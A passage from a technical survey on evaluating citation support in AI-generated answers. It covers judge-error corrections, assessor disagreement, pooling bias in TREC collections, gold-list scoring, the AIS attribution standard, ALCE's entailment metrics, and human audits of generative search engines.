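Suppose the assessor finds support for 58% of B's sampled citations, and the judge accepts 76% of the same sample but 72% of all B's citations. The sample was probably a little better than average, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate drops to 58 + 0.5 × (72 − 76) = 56%. The best value of λ is smaller for a worse judge, and with a useless judge the method uses only the hand labels. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ got the direction right but put the difference at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its confidence interval missed the true value. The Rogan–Gladen correction with separate samples gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

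One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it works even when the true rate differs between the hand-checked sample and the full test, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by making the share of positive cases differ between the two sets. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores, was off by as much as 0.14.

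But it is easier to assume that proviso than to check it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a model's verdicts on whether pairs of review comments are similar. It estimates the model's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) from comparisons involving AI reviews, but also applies the correction to pairs written entirely by people. The paper calls this transfer "a plausible but untested assumption". The equivalent for citations would be to check a judge on one assistant's answers and apply the result to another's, and the example of A and B shows that this is dangerous.

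Very small samples can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. It estimated the specificity for one catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. The labelling form also displayed the model judge's verdict, which could have influenced the human labellers. A hand check of citations should hide the judge's verdict, since an assessor who leans towards it will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

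Correcting for judges' errors can change a practical conclusion. Goldberg and colleagues had expert judges recheck a sample of the labels that cheaper judges had assigned. In some comparisons, one search engine had seemed significantly better than another, but the difference disappeared once they allowed for the cheaper judges' errors.

### Disagreement that more care does not remove

All these corrections assume that the careful assessor's label is correct, but sometimes it is only one reasonable reading. Goldberg and colleagues repeat an example from web search, in which someone who enters "gps" could want a shop, the US government's site gps.gov or an encyclopedia article. Two assessors who interpret the query differently will give different labels however closely they read. Goldberg and colleagues therefore recommend finding out why assessors disagree before treating the disagreement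 as error.

Parry and colleagues had their annotators write down how they interpreted each query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined someone whose sibling has cerebral palsy and who wants to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who knows the terms and wants only the specific types. This second annotator rejected almost every passage, and agreement on the query was close to chance. The team later gave annotators fixed descriptions for three queries, but agreement still varied greatly between them. They concluded that ambiguous query wording was the main source of disagreement.

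It remains unsettled how much disagreement is of this kind. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a study of legal searches that attributed most assessor errors to plain failure to follow the guidelines. However, that study examined only the labels that participants appealed, which were the ones they thought indefensible. The paper also cites a study in which more detailed instructions did not reduce errors.

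Support should leave less room for interpretation than relevance, because the assessor has a particular sentence to check and needn't guess what a searcher wanted. But people still disagree about support labels, and some of the disputes among Parry and colleagues' annotators also apply to support. For the query "do goldfish grow", a passage might refer to the fish only as "they". Some annotators filled in the missing word from the context, while others rejected passages that didn't make sense by themselves. Suppose an answer claims that a heart drug cut admissions by 30%. The cited passage might read "It cut admissions by 30%", with the drug named only in the paragraph before. Whether the passage supports the claim then depends on whether the assessor may read the rest of the page. Or the passage might report that admissions fell "by nearly a third", which one assessor accepts for 30% and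 another grades as partial support.

A guideline can settle such cases, but it also determines what the rate measures. Suppose that out of 100 citations, 70 give support on any reading, 20 give none, and 10 give support only if the assessor may use the surrounding page. The true rate is 70% under the strict rule and 80% under the lenient one, and a correction based on hand labels will recover the rate for whichever rule the assessor followed. If an evaluator reports both rates and their rules, readers can use the one that matches how they check sources.

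## Pooling bias: how unjudged sources come to count as wrong

Assessors read very few of the documents in a large collection. At TREC, they label only the pool, usually the top 50 to 100 documents from each run, and every other document counts as irrelevant. Soboroff (2010) calls this the pooling assumption and says it is not true.

Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant does the most harm to systems that arrive later. Suppose seven of a new search engine's first ten results are relevant, but three of the seven ranked too low in every earlier run to enter the pool. The engine's precision is then scored as 0.4 instead of 0.7. For this reason, a talk at CLEF (2020), a European conference on retrieval evaluation, distinguished two requirements for a test collection. A collection is *fair* if it has no bias against the systems that helped to build it, and *reusable* if it is also fair to systems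 that did not.

### Zobel's leave-out test

Zobel's (1998) method estimates the harm without new judging. It uses the official labels to score a run that contributed to the pool, then deletes the relevant documents that only this run contributed and scores the run again. Nobody would have judged those documents without the run, so the drop in score is roughly what the run would have lost by arriving after the pool had closed.

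On the early TREC collections the average drop was small, at 2.2% for TREC-3 and 0.5% for TREC-5. TREC's organisers later made the test stricter by deleting all of a research group's contributions at once, since one group's runs tend to find the same documents. The average drop for TREC-8's main collection was still only 0.8%, and changing assessors can move scores by as much. Two cross-language collections had larger average drops, of 6.3% and 8.0%, because few groups had taken part in some of the languages.

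Zobel concluded that comparisons between systems were reliable but that recall was overestimated, because many relevant documents had probably never been found. If a run finds 60 of the 100 known relevant documents, its recall appears to be 60%. If 50 more exist and the run found 10 of them, its true recall is 70 out of 150, or 47%. According to NIST's summary of the study, the rankings remained reliable because the missing documents were spread fairly evenly across systems, although they were spread very unevenly across topics.

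The test has a blind spot, though. If all the runs miss the same relevant documents, deleting one run's contributions can't reveal the loss.

### The run that exposed a bias towards title words

In 2005 TREC reused 50 old topics with a new collection, AQUAINT, which had about 1.03 million news stories, roughly twice as many documents as the old collection. Fifty runs contributed their top 55 documents for each topic. The runs were unusually diverse, so NIST expected a good pool. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes how a single run revealed a problem.

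This run, sab05ror1, built its queries from the 250 terms that occurred most often in the old collection's relevant documents, whereas many search systems give heavy weight to the words in a topic's title. Its overall performance was only slightly above the median, but about 405 of the 2,750 documents it put into the pool were relevant documents that no other run had contributed. That was a higher proportion than for any earlier run on TREC's main collections. In the leave-out test, its mean average precision fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of almost a quarter. The next largest loss was 12%, for a run in which people had filtered the results by hand, and no other run lost more than 8%.

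To find out what the other 49 runs had missed, Buckley and colleagues measured how often the words of a topic's title occur in a set of documents. For a topic *T* with *t<sub>T</sub>* title words and a set of documents *C*, the measure is

$$\text{titlestat}_T = \frac{1}{t_T}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{|C_t|}{\min(|C|,\ \text{df}_t)}$$

where *C<sub>t</sub>* is the part of *C* that contains the word *t*, and df<sub>t</sub> is the number of documents in the whole collection that contain it. Suppose the title is "hospital admissions" and the set has ten documents, nine with "hospital" and five with "admissions". Then titlestat is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The minimum in the denominator only matters for rare words. A word that occurs in four documents altogether can't be in all ten, so its count is divided by four.

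| Set of documents | Average titlestat |
|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the old collection | 0.588 |
| Relevant documents in AQUAINT | 0.719 |
| Everything sab05ror1 retrieved from AQUAINT | 0.388 |
| Everything the other runs retrieved from AQUAINT | 0.600 |
| Relevant documents that only sab05ror1 contributed | 0.530 |

Documents judged relevant used more title words in AQUAINT than in the old collection on 48 of the 50 topics. The topics were identical and both collections were mostly news, so a real change in the wording of relevant documents seems unlikely. It is more likely that the pool missed relevant documents with few title words.

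This can happen even when every search system behaves sensibly. Documents with the title words usually belong near the top, and a larger collection has more of them, so they take up more of the top ranks. Runs had got past most of these documents by rank 55 in the old collection but not in AQUAINT, where the relevant documents with other vocabulary were further down and nobody judged them. A pool depth that is adequate for half a million documents may therefore be too shallow for a million.

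The web collections of 2004 and 2005, with 25 million pages each, were probably worse. On average, a title word occurred in almost nine out of ten of their known relevant documents. Yet the average drop in the leave-out test for 2005 was a tolerable 3.9%, because most runs had searched by title words and so had missed the same pages. Buckley and colleagues admit that their evidence for bias in these collections is circumstantial, and a high titlestat proves little by itself. An earlier web collection of 250,000 pages had a titlestat of 0.850. When the researchers built a run like sab05ror1 for it and judged 15 new pages per topic, however, they found less than one new relevant page per topic.

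The systems that built a biased pool can still be compared with one another. The bias can only lower a new system's score, so if the new system outscores the old ones, the improvement is real. But a better system may look no better than the old ones. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a system that searches by concepts instead of specific words, as much search software does today.

### Remedies and their limits

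Judging further down the rankings would help, but assessors' time is limited. *Move-to-front pooling* uses that time better by taking the next document from whichever run has just produced a relevant one. With as many documents to judge as a depth-50 pool, it found 79% of the relevant documents in the official pool, while assessors read only 48% of the irrelevant ones. Buckley and colleagues estimate that it could reach about depth 200 with the number of judgments needed for a depth-100 pool. That isn't deep enough for a collection of 25 million pages, where title words were still very common at rank 1,000.

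Another approach is to use a different score, such as *bpref*, which counts how often a run places a document judged irrelevant above one judged relevant and ignores unjudged documents. This removes the automatic penalty for retrieving unjudged documents, but the judged documents still have to be a fair sample, and in a biased pool they are not. A concept-based system would be scored on the few title-word documents it happened to retrieve rather than the ones it is good at finding. On the large web collections, bpref and mean average precision ranked the systems almost identically, so bpref did not reveal the bias.

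*Inferred measures* estimate a run's score from a random sample of documents. Labels for 10 to 20% of a pool can be enough to estimate mean average precision accurately, but a sample of the pool can't represent documents outside it. Soboroff (2007) describes a 2006 TREC experiment in which assessors judged a shallow pool and then a random sample from deeper in the rankings. The systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool. This doesn't establish which ranking was right, because deep samples contain fewer relevant documents, which makes them noisier.

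Evaluators can also judge the unjudged documents later, increasingly with a model. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) object in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that a general model used as a judge may also be the ranker under test, and would then approve its own choices. They instead train a small classifier for each topic on one assessor's labels. With as few as 128 labels per topic, this method ranked systems more accurately than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant, especially when the pool came from only a few runs. They tested it by hiding some runs' documents and having the classifiers predict the official labels. Every test document had therefore been in the original pool, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would judge relevant documents that all the original runs had missed.

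### Gold lists and single correct citations

Evaluations of citations have the same gap wherever they compare an answer's sources with a fixed list. Suppose an evaluator has a *gold list* of acceptable sources for the question about the heart drug, and scores an answer by the share of its citations that are on the list. Two answers have ten citations each:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
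| Citations on the gold list | 6 | 8 |
| Citations that support their sentence | 10 | 5 (all on the list) |
| Gold-list score | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Citation precision | 1.0 | 0.5 |

B scores higher than A against the gold list, even though its citation precision is half of A's. A loses four points out of ten because nobody had judged four of its sources. B gains three because the list records only that a source is acceptable for the question, so a listed source counts as correct even when it is attached to the wrong sentence.

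The remedies from retrieval don't fully fix this. If an assessor judged A's four unlisted sources and added them to the list, A would rise to 1.0, but B would stay at 0.8. If the evaluator ignored unlisted sources, as bpref ignores unjudged documents, both answers would get a perfect score, because the list doesn't record sources that an assessor has rejected.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest possible gold list, with one paper for each citation. A model is given a passage from a scientific paper with its citation masked. It searches a scholarly index and picks a paper, which counts as correct only if the original author cited it. On 299 passages, the team's own small model picked the cited paper 59.8% of the time, and the best model tested, Gemma 4 31B, did so 72.0% of the time. The 28% of Gemma's answers counted as wrong may include papers that support the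 passage just as well as the one the author cited.

Choi and colleagues say they measure whether a model finds the source the author cited, and leave support and alternative valid citations to a later stage. A single correct answer makes sense for that purpose. But they also train their model with a reward of 1 for the author's paper and 0 for any other, so a well-supported alternative earns the same reward as an irrelevant paper.

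Their test set may also have a bias like AQUAINT's. They kept a passage only if at least one query made from its text returned the cited paper among the top search results. This guarantees that a model can find the paper, but it probably removes passages whose vocabulary differs from their source's. Searching for the first eight content words of the passage and taking the top result was right 35.5% of the time.

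Lists of key facts can be incomplete in the same way. *Still Fresh?* (2026) used a language model to extract key facts from questions and answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and then used those facts as queries to find documents to judge. Drawing the pool from several search methods helps, but if the Stack Overflow answers omit a correct point, it won't be on the list, and documents about it are less likely to enter the pool. The automatic version of the TREC 2025 track on grounded answers has a similar limit, because its key facts come from documents that already have a relevance grade. An answer that cites an unjudged page for a correct new fact gets no credit for that fact.

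Even a single sentence can have unjudged sources. If a protocol judges only the first citation, a sentence with a poor first citation and a good second one counts as unsupported.

### Giving credit for alternatives

*RWGBench*, the benchmark for related-work sections, uses the citations in the original authors' section as its gold list, but allows that several choices of citation may be defensible. It therefore reports two kinds of recall. Exact recall is the share of the authors' citations that the model also chose. For soft recall, an entailment model compares the abstract of each paper the authors cited with the abstracts of the model's choices, and the best match counts:

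$$\text{soft recall} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\ \max_{m \in M}\ \big[P(\text{entailment}) + 0.5\,P(\text{neutral})\big]$$

Here *H* is the human authors' set of citations and *M* is the model's. With GPT-5.5 and semantic search, exact recall was 0.175 and soft recall was 0.879. For one paper, exact recall was zero and soft recall was 0.984.

The first figure is almost certainly too harsh, but the second is too generous to count as a correction. A paper gets half credit for being neutral towards the authors' choice, and a model that cites more papers has more chances of a good match. Soft recall also compares papers only with other papers, not with the sentence that cites them. A high score therefore means that the model cited the right sort of paper, but it doesn't show whether any citation supports its claim.

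*RWGBench* has a better test of what a gold list is worth, because it also gives models the authors' own citations to work from:

| GPT-5.5, standard prompt | Papers found by search | Authors' own citations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations on the gold list | 0.104 | 1.000 |
| Exact recall | 0.175 | 0.971 |
| Support score | 0.528 | 0.554 |

The share of citations on the list rose almost tenfold, but the support score barely changed. With a prompt that stressed grounding, the support score fell slightly, from 0.689 to 0.665. The human authors scored 0.866, so the systems had plenty of room to improve. The support score is crude because it relies on abstracts and gives half credit for neutral ones. Still, these results are strong evidence that choosing listed sources and using them correctly are different skills. Across the systems tested, the correlation between exact recall and the support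 score was −0.13.

A list of facts can cause the same problem as a list of sources. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) describes MiRAGE, a framework for judging answers based on text, audio or video. It first splits each sentence into single facts. The *collection* variant of its citation score checks each fact against the cited document itself. The *reference* variant checks it against a list of facts that people have written down from that document, which takes much less computation than having a model process a video. But this variant counts a fact as unsupported if it is in the video and missing from the list.

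They compared both variants with human judgements of articles written from videos. The table gives Kendall's tau:

| Citation score | Agreement with ratings of overall quality | Agreement with judgements of whether the videos support the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference variant | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Collection variant | −0.10 | 0.27 |

Each variant agrees with one kind of human judgement and disagrees with the other. The correlations are weak and come from three systems and ten topics, and the checking model was far from perfect on video. The contrast is much clearer in the framework's separate score for factual accuracy, which ignores citations. On that score, the collection variant had a tau of 0.73 with the human judgements of support, against −0.07 for the reference variant. Martin and colleagues recommend the reference variants for quick checks and the collection variants for a full evaluation.

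### A pool of evidence for scientific claims

For *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) built a pool in which assessors judged support directly. They had four systems search 500,000 research abstracts for evidence supporting or refuting each of 279 scientific claims. They then pooled each system's 250 most confident findings, which left 732 claim-abstract pairs after removing duplicates. Annotators found evidence in 251 of them (34%). Another 209 pairs came from an older dataset, whose makers had found them by following citations in papers.

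Those older pairs allow a rare check on a pool because they were found without it. The four systems would have brought 171 of the 209 (82%) into the pool, and the other 38 would have been counted as non-evidence. The loss could be greater for the rest of the collection, since the systems had been developed on the older dataset.

Wadden and colleagues also ran a leave-out test, scoring systems by F1, which combines precision and recall. Three of the four systems lost about 15% of their score when their own contributions were removed from the pool. A fifth system, ARSJoint, became available after the pool was complete and scored 41.4, compared with 50.3 for a system called ParagraphJoint. Without its own contributions, ParagraphJoint would have scored 42.3, so almost all of its lead came from having helped to build the pool. Wadden and colleagues therefore recommend comparing new systems with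 the leave-out scores, which any benchmark with a pool could report with little extra work.

This doesn't help with evidence that every system missed. For each claim, all four systems chose from the same 50 abstracts, which a search had selected by shared words. An abstract that described the same finding in different terms might never have reached any of them. Of the 209 older pairs, 22 failed at this stage.

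### Why judging each claim against its source is not enough

An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by dropping the list and reading each cited passage alongside the sentence that cites it. Everything in the answer then gets judged, and new sources are treated the same as well-known ones. This works for citation precision and also for citation recall, which counts only the answer's own sentences. In the gold-list example, A would score 1.0 and B would score 0.5.

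But reading the cited passages can't reveal what the answer left out. One of the claims in SciFact-Open is that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer. Most of the evidence in the collection refutes it, but one abstract suggests a lower risk of thyroid cancer. An answer that reported only the thyroid finding, and cited that abstract, would have perfect citation precision and recall but would badly mislead someone asking about alcohol and cancer. Conflicting evidence is fairly common, appearing for 16 of the 81 claims with at least two abstracts of evidence.

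To penalise the omission, an evaluator has to know that the other abstracts exist, which means searching the collection and labelling what the search finds. This creates another pool, but here an answer can leave out an unjudged source without penalty, whereas scoring against a gold list penalises answers that cite one.

Companies that run their own assistants can rarely build such a pool. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re:CAP* that these companies' collections can exceed 100 million passages and change continually, and that pooling needs several different search systems and new labels after each change. The paper's alternative starts from a finished answer. A language model lists the topics that the answer and its sources cover, writes questions about topics that seem to be missing, and uses them to search again. A model judge then keeps the documents that add something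 new.

Human annotators checked 123 documents that this method found but three standard searches, each 500 documents deep, missed. They judged that 78.9% added information to the original answer. Adding information was fairly easy because the original answer drew on only ten documents, but the result does show that an answer can be faithful to its sources and still omit a lot. The method is less useful for finding contrary evidence, because it discards any document that the judge labels "contradictory". It might reveal that an answer about the heart drug left out the side effects, but it would probably discard the passage reporting that admissions fell by only 13%.

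## Attribution as entailment: the "according to the source" test and its automatic versions

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule for deciding whether a cited passage supports a sentence, called *Attributable to Identified Sources* (AIS). A sentence is attributable to a source if a reader who has seen the source would agree with the sentence when it begins with "According to the source". Many later evaluations have adopted this rule.

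### The definition

The simplest case is a *standalone proposition*, a statement that a reader can understand with no context except the date. Let *s* be the statement and *P* the set of passages that the system cites. Then *s*, read as of time *t*, is attributable to *P* if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence.

For example, let *s* be "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The source is a paragraph that says he was born on 25 February 1943 and the album was released in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out, so *s* passes. *P* can also hold several passages that support *s* only in combination, much like the sets of sentences in Cooper's logical relevance. The time matters for statements like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago". A source that dates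 his death to 2001 supports this in 2021 but not in 2010.

Many sentences in a conversation are not standalone. "He was 25 years old" has no clear meaning until the reader knows who "he" is and when he was 25. The definition therefore uses the sentence's *explicature*, a paraphrase with the same meaning that makes sense without the earlier conversation. In full, a sentence *s* in a context *c* is AIS if it meets four conditions:

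1. The system provides *P* along with *s*.
2. A reader can interpret *s* in the context *c*.
3. The explicature of *s* is a standalone proposition, which rules out questions and commands.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*", followed by the explicature.

Context thus helps to settle what the sentence claims, but all the evidence has to come from *P*.

### Two steps, with the source hidden first

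The annotation follows the same order. Annotators first see the sentence and any earlier conversation, without the source, and decide whether they understand everything in the sentence. If they do, they see the source and decide whether it fully supports the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source in the first step, because readers will use it to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out. An annotator who takes a missing name from the source would then be checking the source partly against itself.

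The second step is strict. A page that gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened does not support the claim that it opened in "late 1904". Annotators must also ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the sentence answers the user's question. AIS therefore measures only support, so the retracted paper on the heart drug would pass.

Five annotators judged each example in four datasets. The table gives their agreement as the share of pairs of judgements that matched and as Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges.

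| Task | Alpha, interpretable | Alpha, attributable | Matching pairs, attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions in conversation (QReCC) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Informative chat (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 88% |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 89% |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 92% |

These figures are good for a task that requires close reading, but the annotators were full-time staff who had trained on it over several rounds. They agreed less with experts than with one another. When two of the paper's authors judged 50 examples each from QReCC and the news summaries, alpha for attribution between annotators and experts was 0.54 and 0.61, respectively. The experts were usually stricter. For instance, one answer named a fund that John Mayer had created, but the matching sentence in the source gave only his surname. The annotators accepted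 the answer and the experts did not.

### Why a topically adjacent source fails

The definition requires every piece of information in the sentence to follow from the source, so a source gets no credit for being on the right subject or resembling the sentence. The design passage contains no result, so nobody could truthfully write "According to this passage, the drug cut hospital admissions by 30%".

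In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, the source even answers the user's question. The user asked which other album the band The Verve had released besides *A Northern Soul*, and the source described the recording of *Urban Hymns*, the band's third album. But the system repeated a statement from earlier in the conversation, that the band's turmoil continued into *A Northern Soul*, and all five annotators marked this reply as not attributable. A reply can also be attributable without answering the question. Asked in what era the British Invasion in music took place, a system listed bands that had led it. This reply was attributable because the source had the same list.

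An experiment with QReCC tests this more broadly. Rashkin and colleagues trained one version of a small language model to answer with access to the source document and another to answer from the conversation alone. Annotators then compared both sets of answers with the same documents. Of the interpretable answers, 88% were attributable when the model was given the document and 25% when it was not. Both versions answered the same questions, so their answers were presumably on much the same subjects. If the annotators had been rewarding closeness of subject, the gap would have been much smaller.

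A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The design passage, the 13% passage and a passage that gives the 30% figure without the year would all get the label "not fully attributable".

### How ALCE turns the test into two scores

Human judgements of this kind are slow and expensive. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (*Attributed Question Answering*, 2022) kept human ratings as the gold standard but found that an automatic metric correlated with them well enough to guide development. Gao, Yen and colleagues (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023) built ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations without human judges. Nine studies had reused ALCE by August 2025, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025).

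ALCE replaces the generic hearer with TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. The model's output, φ(source, sentence), is 1 if the source text entails the sentence and 0 otherwise. Each sentence *s* in an answer has a set of citations *C*, and each citation *c* is a 100-word passage.

*Citation recall* is a score for the sentence. The program joins all the cited passages into one text and runs the model once:

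$$\text{recall}(s) = 1 \iff C \neq \emptyset \;\text{ and }\; \phi(\text{concat}(C),\, s) = 1$$

*Citation precision* is a score for each citation. A citation is "irrelevant" if it does not support the sentence by itself and the other citations support the sentence without it:

$$c \text{ is irrelevant} \iff \phi(c, s) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; \phi(\text{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}),\, s) = 1$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The program then averages recall over the answer's sentences and precision over its citations.

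Take the sentence "The drug cut hospital admissions by 30% in a 2021 trial", with the results passage and the design passage as its two citations. If the model makes no mistakes, the steps are:

1. The two passages together entail the sentence, so recall is 1.
2. The results passage entails the sentence by itself, so it is not irrelevant and gets 1.
3. The design passage does not entail the sentence, and the sentence still has its support without it. The design passage is irrelevant and gets 0.
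4. Precision is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

If the answer had cited only the design passage, both scores would be 0. ALCE uses "irrelevant" to mean only that a citation contributes nothing to the support. The name is unfortunate, since the design passage is relevant to the claim.

The rule works well when each passage supplies a different part of the evidence. If passage A reports the 30% fall without a year, and passage B gives only the year of the trial, neither is enough alone and removing either breaks the support, so both get 1. But if passage C also gives the year, removing B or C alone leaves the sentence supported, so both count as irrelevant. Precision falls to 1/3, although removing both would leave the sentence unsupported. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises partial support in such cases. They had found no model that could detect partial support reliably, and ChatGPT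 did poorly when they tried it.

A contradiction causes a different problem. If the answer cites the results passage and the 13% passage together, the joined text contains both figures. If the model still outputs 1, the 13% passage counts only as "irrelevant", like the design passage. If it outputs 0, recall is 0 and the results passage loses its credit too.

### What ALCE found, and how far its scores can be trusted

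One of Gao and colleagues' comparisons bears on whether the passage most similar to a sentence also supports it. In the standard method, ChatGPT read five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and a search component then attached the most similar of 100 retrieved passages to each sentence. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the two methods gave about equally correct answers, but citation recall was 73.6% for the standard method and 26.7% for the other. On the open-ended questions of ELI5, the answers from memory were more correct, but their citation recall was only 15.5%, compared with 51.1% for the standard method. The most similar passage usually did not support the sentence, though some sentences may have had no supporting passage to find.

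Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's scores by having people judge the same outputs. Kappa between ALCE and the human judgements was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. People agreed with ALCE on only 66% of the citations it marked as irrelevant, mainly because the entailment model cannot detect partial support.

The averages were much closer. Recall for ChatGPT's standard answers on ASQA was 75.3% by ALCE's automatic metric and 74.7% by human judgment. The gap grew when Gao and colleagues used the metric to choose answers. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This raised recall by 8.6 points on the automatic metric but by only 4.6 points by human judgment. Nearly half of the apparent improvement came from selecting answers that the entailment model scored too highly, so the metric's errors depended on the system being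 evaluated.

A system can also get near-perfect citation scores by copying. An answer that consisted of the top search result, with a citation to that result, scored 99.4% on both recall and precision. ALCE's separate measures of fluency and correctness catch this, so its citation scores mean little without them.

### A separate class for insufficient evidence

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of failure. A citation is *attributable* if the source fully supports the answer, *contradictory* if the two conflict, and *extrapolatory* if the source lacks enough information to check the answer. In the paper's example of an extrapolatory citation, New Bing's answer put the highest average petrol price in the US, as of June 2022, at $6.34 a gallon, in California. The cited news story was about record petrol prices,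 but the excerpt in the paper gives only a national average and the number of states above $5.

Topically adjacent sources fit naturally in the extrapolatory class, which separates the design passage from the 13% passage. But the class also includes partial support and sources on entirely different subjects. To make training examples, Yue and colleagues searched with the question and kept retrieved documents that lacked the answer. For a question about which apostle had a thorn in his side, one such document was an encyclopedia article on the Old English letter thorn. A model can learn to reject documents like that without learning much about how to judge whether a source supports a claim.

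They tested models on 242 real examples from New Bing, which they had labelled themselves. With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 87 for attributable citations, 90 for extrapolatory ones and 45 for contradictory ones. New Bing ran on GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have had an advantage as the judge.

About 31% of GPT-4's errors came from missing a fine detail. One answer claimed that people in the early 1800s believed ketchup could treat indigestion, jaundice and diarrhoea. The source described a Dr Bennett who recommended tomatoes for these complaints and published recipes for ketchup pills, but the excerpt gave no date. Yue and colleagues labelled the claim extrapolatory, while GPT-4 labelled it attributable. In another case, GPT-4 accepted a source that gave an average salary of $132,147 as support for a claim of $131,930, because the figures were close.

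### Audits of answer engines

In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang carried out the best-known human audit of live systems, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). They put 1,450 questions to each of four services, drawing on sources that included old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. A team of 34 trained annotators used the AIS test to judge whether each sentence's citations fully supported it, and also judged whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. They rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed from 1 to 5.

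Liu and colleagues' precision rule handles partial support better than ALCE's. It counts a partly supporting citation if the citations together fully support the sentence and no single one does. Passages A, B and C in the earlier example would therefore score 3/3.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness | Word overlap with evidence (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
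| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 | 31.3 |

YouChat, which often gave no citations, lowered the widely quoted average recall to 51.5%. The other three engines averaged 65%.

More surprisingly, citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived usefulness. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, so its citations usually supported its sentences, but the copied sentences didn't always help the user. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The sources supported these statements, but both were largely irrelevant to the question.

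This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The correlation can be reproduced from the averages in the table, so it rests on four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by only 0.28 on a five-point scale. It does show that users could not rely on an answer's apparent usefulness as a sign of good citations, since the engine with the worst citations got the highest usefulness rating.

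All four engines have changed or disappeared since, so these rates are out of date. The newest comparable figure is for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which one claim in nine lacked support from its cited sources. That is much better than the 2023 average, but the analysis counted individual claims rather than whole sentences. If a sentence has three claims, each with an independent 8/9 chance of support, the sentence is fully supported only about 70% of the time, since (8/9)³ ≈ 0.70.

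*Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026), from the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, reports a less favourable figure from an audit of Perplexity by Haus Research. Of 1,826 citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies, 34.7% led to a page that would not open or had none of the cited figures. This rate combines failures of reliability and support. Looking for the cited figures is also a rough test of support, since a page could contain the right number but use it for something else.

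Other recent audits examine the sources themselves. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which covers four engines and 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, a detection tool classed about 16% of the distinct cited sources as AI-generated. That may be a reason to doubt their reliability, but they can still support the sentences that cite them. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out in its review of such audits that the displayed citations do not show everything an engine has read. A sentence with a bad citation might therefore come from a page that the engine visited but did not cite.

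### Partial support and shared words

In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) tested the automatic metrics against the judgements that Liu and colleagues had collected. They used 12,681 pairs of sentences and citations, of which the annotators had graded 6,616 as full support, 1,445 as partial and 4,620 as none. They cut the cited pages into chunks of up to 150 words and scored each chunk against the sentence. The table gives the percentage chance that a metric scores a random chunk from the better of two grades above one from the worse, where guessing would give 50.

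| Metric | Full against none | Full against partial | Partial against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (the entailment model in ALCE) | 92.6 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| AlignScore (a smaller model of the same kind) | 90.8 | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| BERTScore (a measure of similarity) | 91.6 | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5, grading from 0 to 2 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 55.5 |

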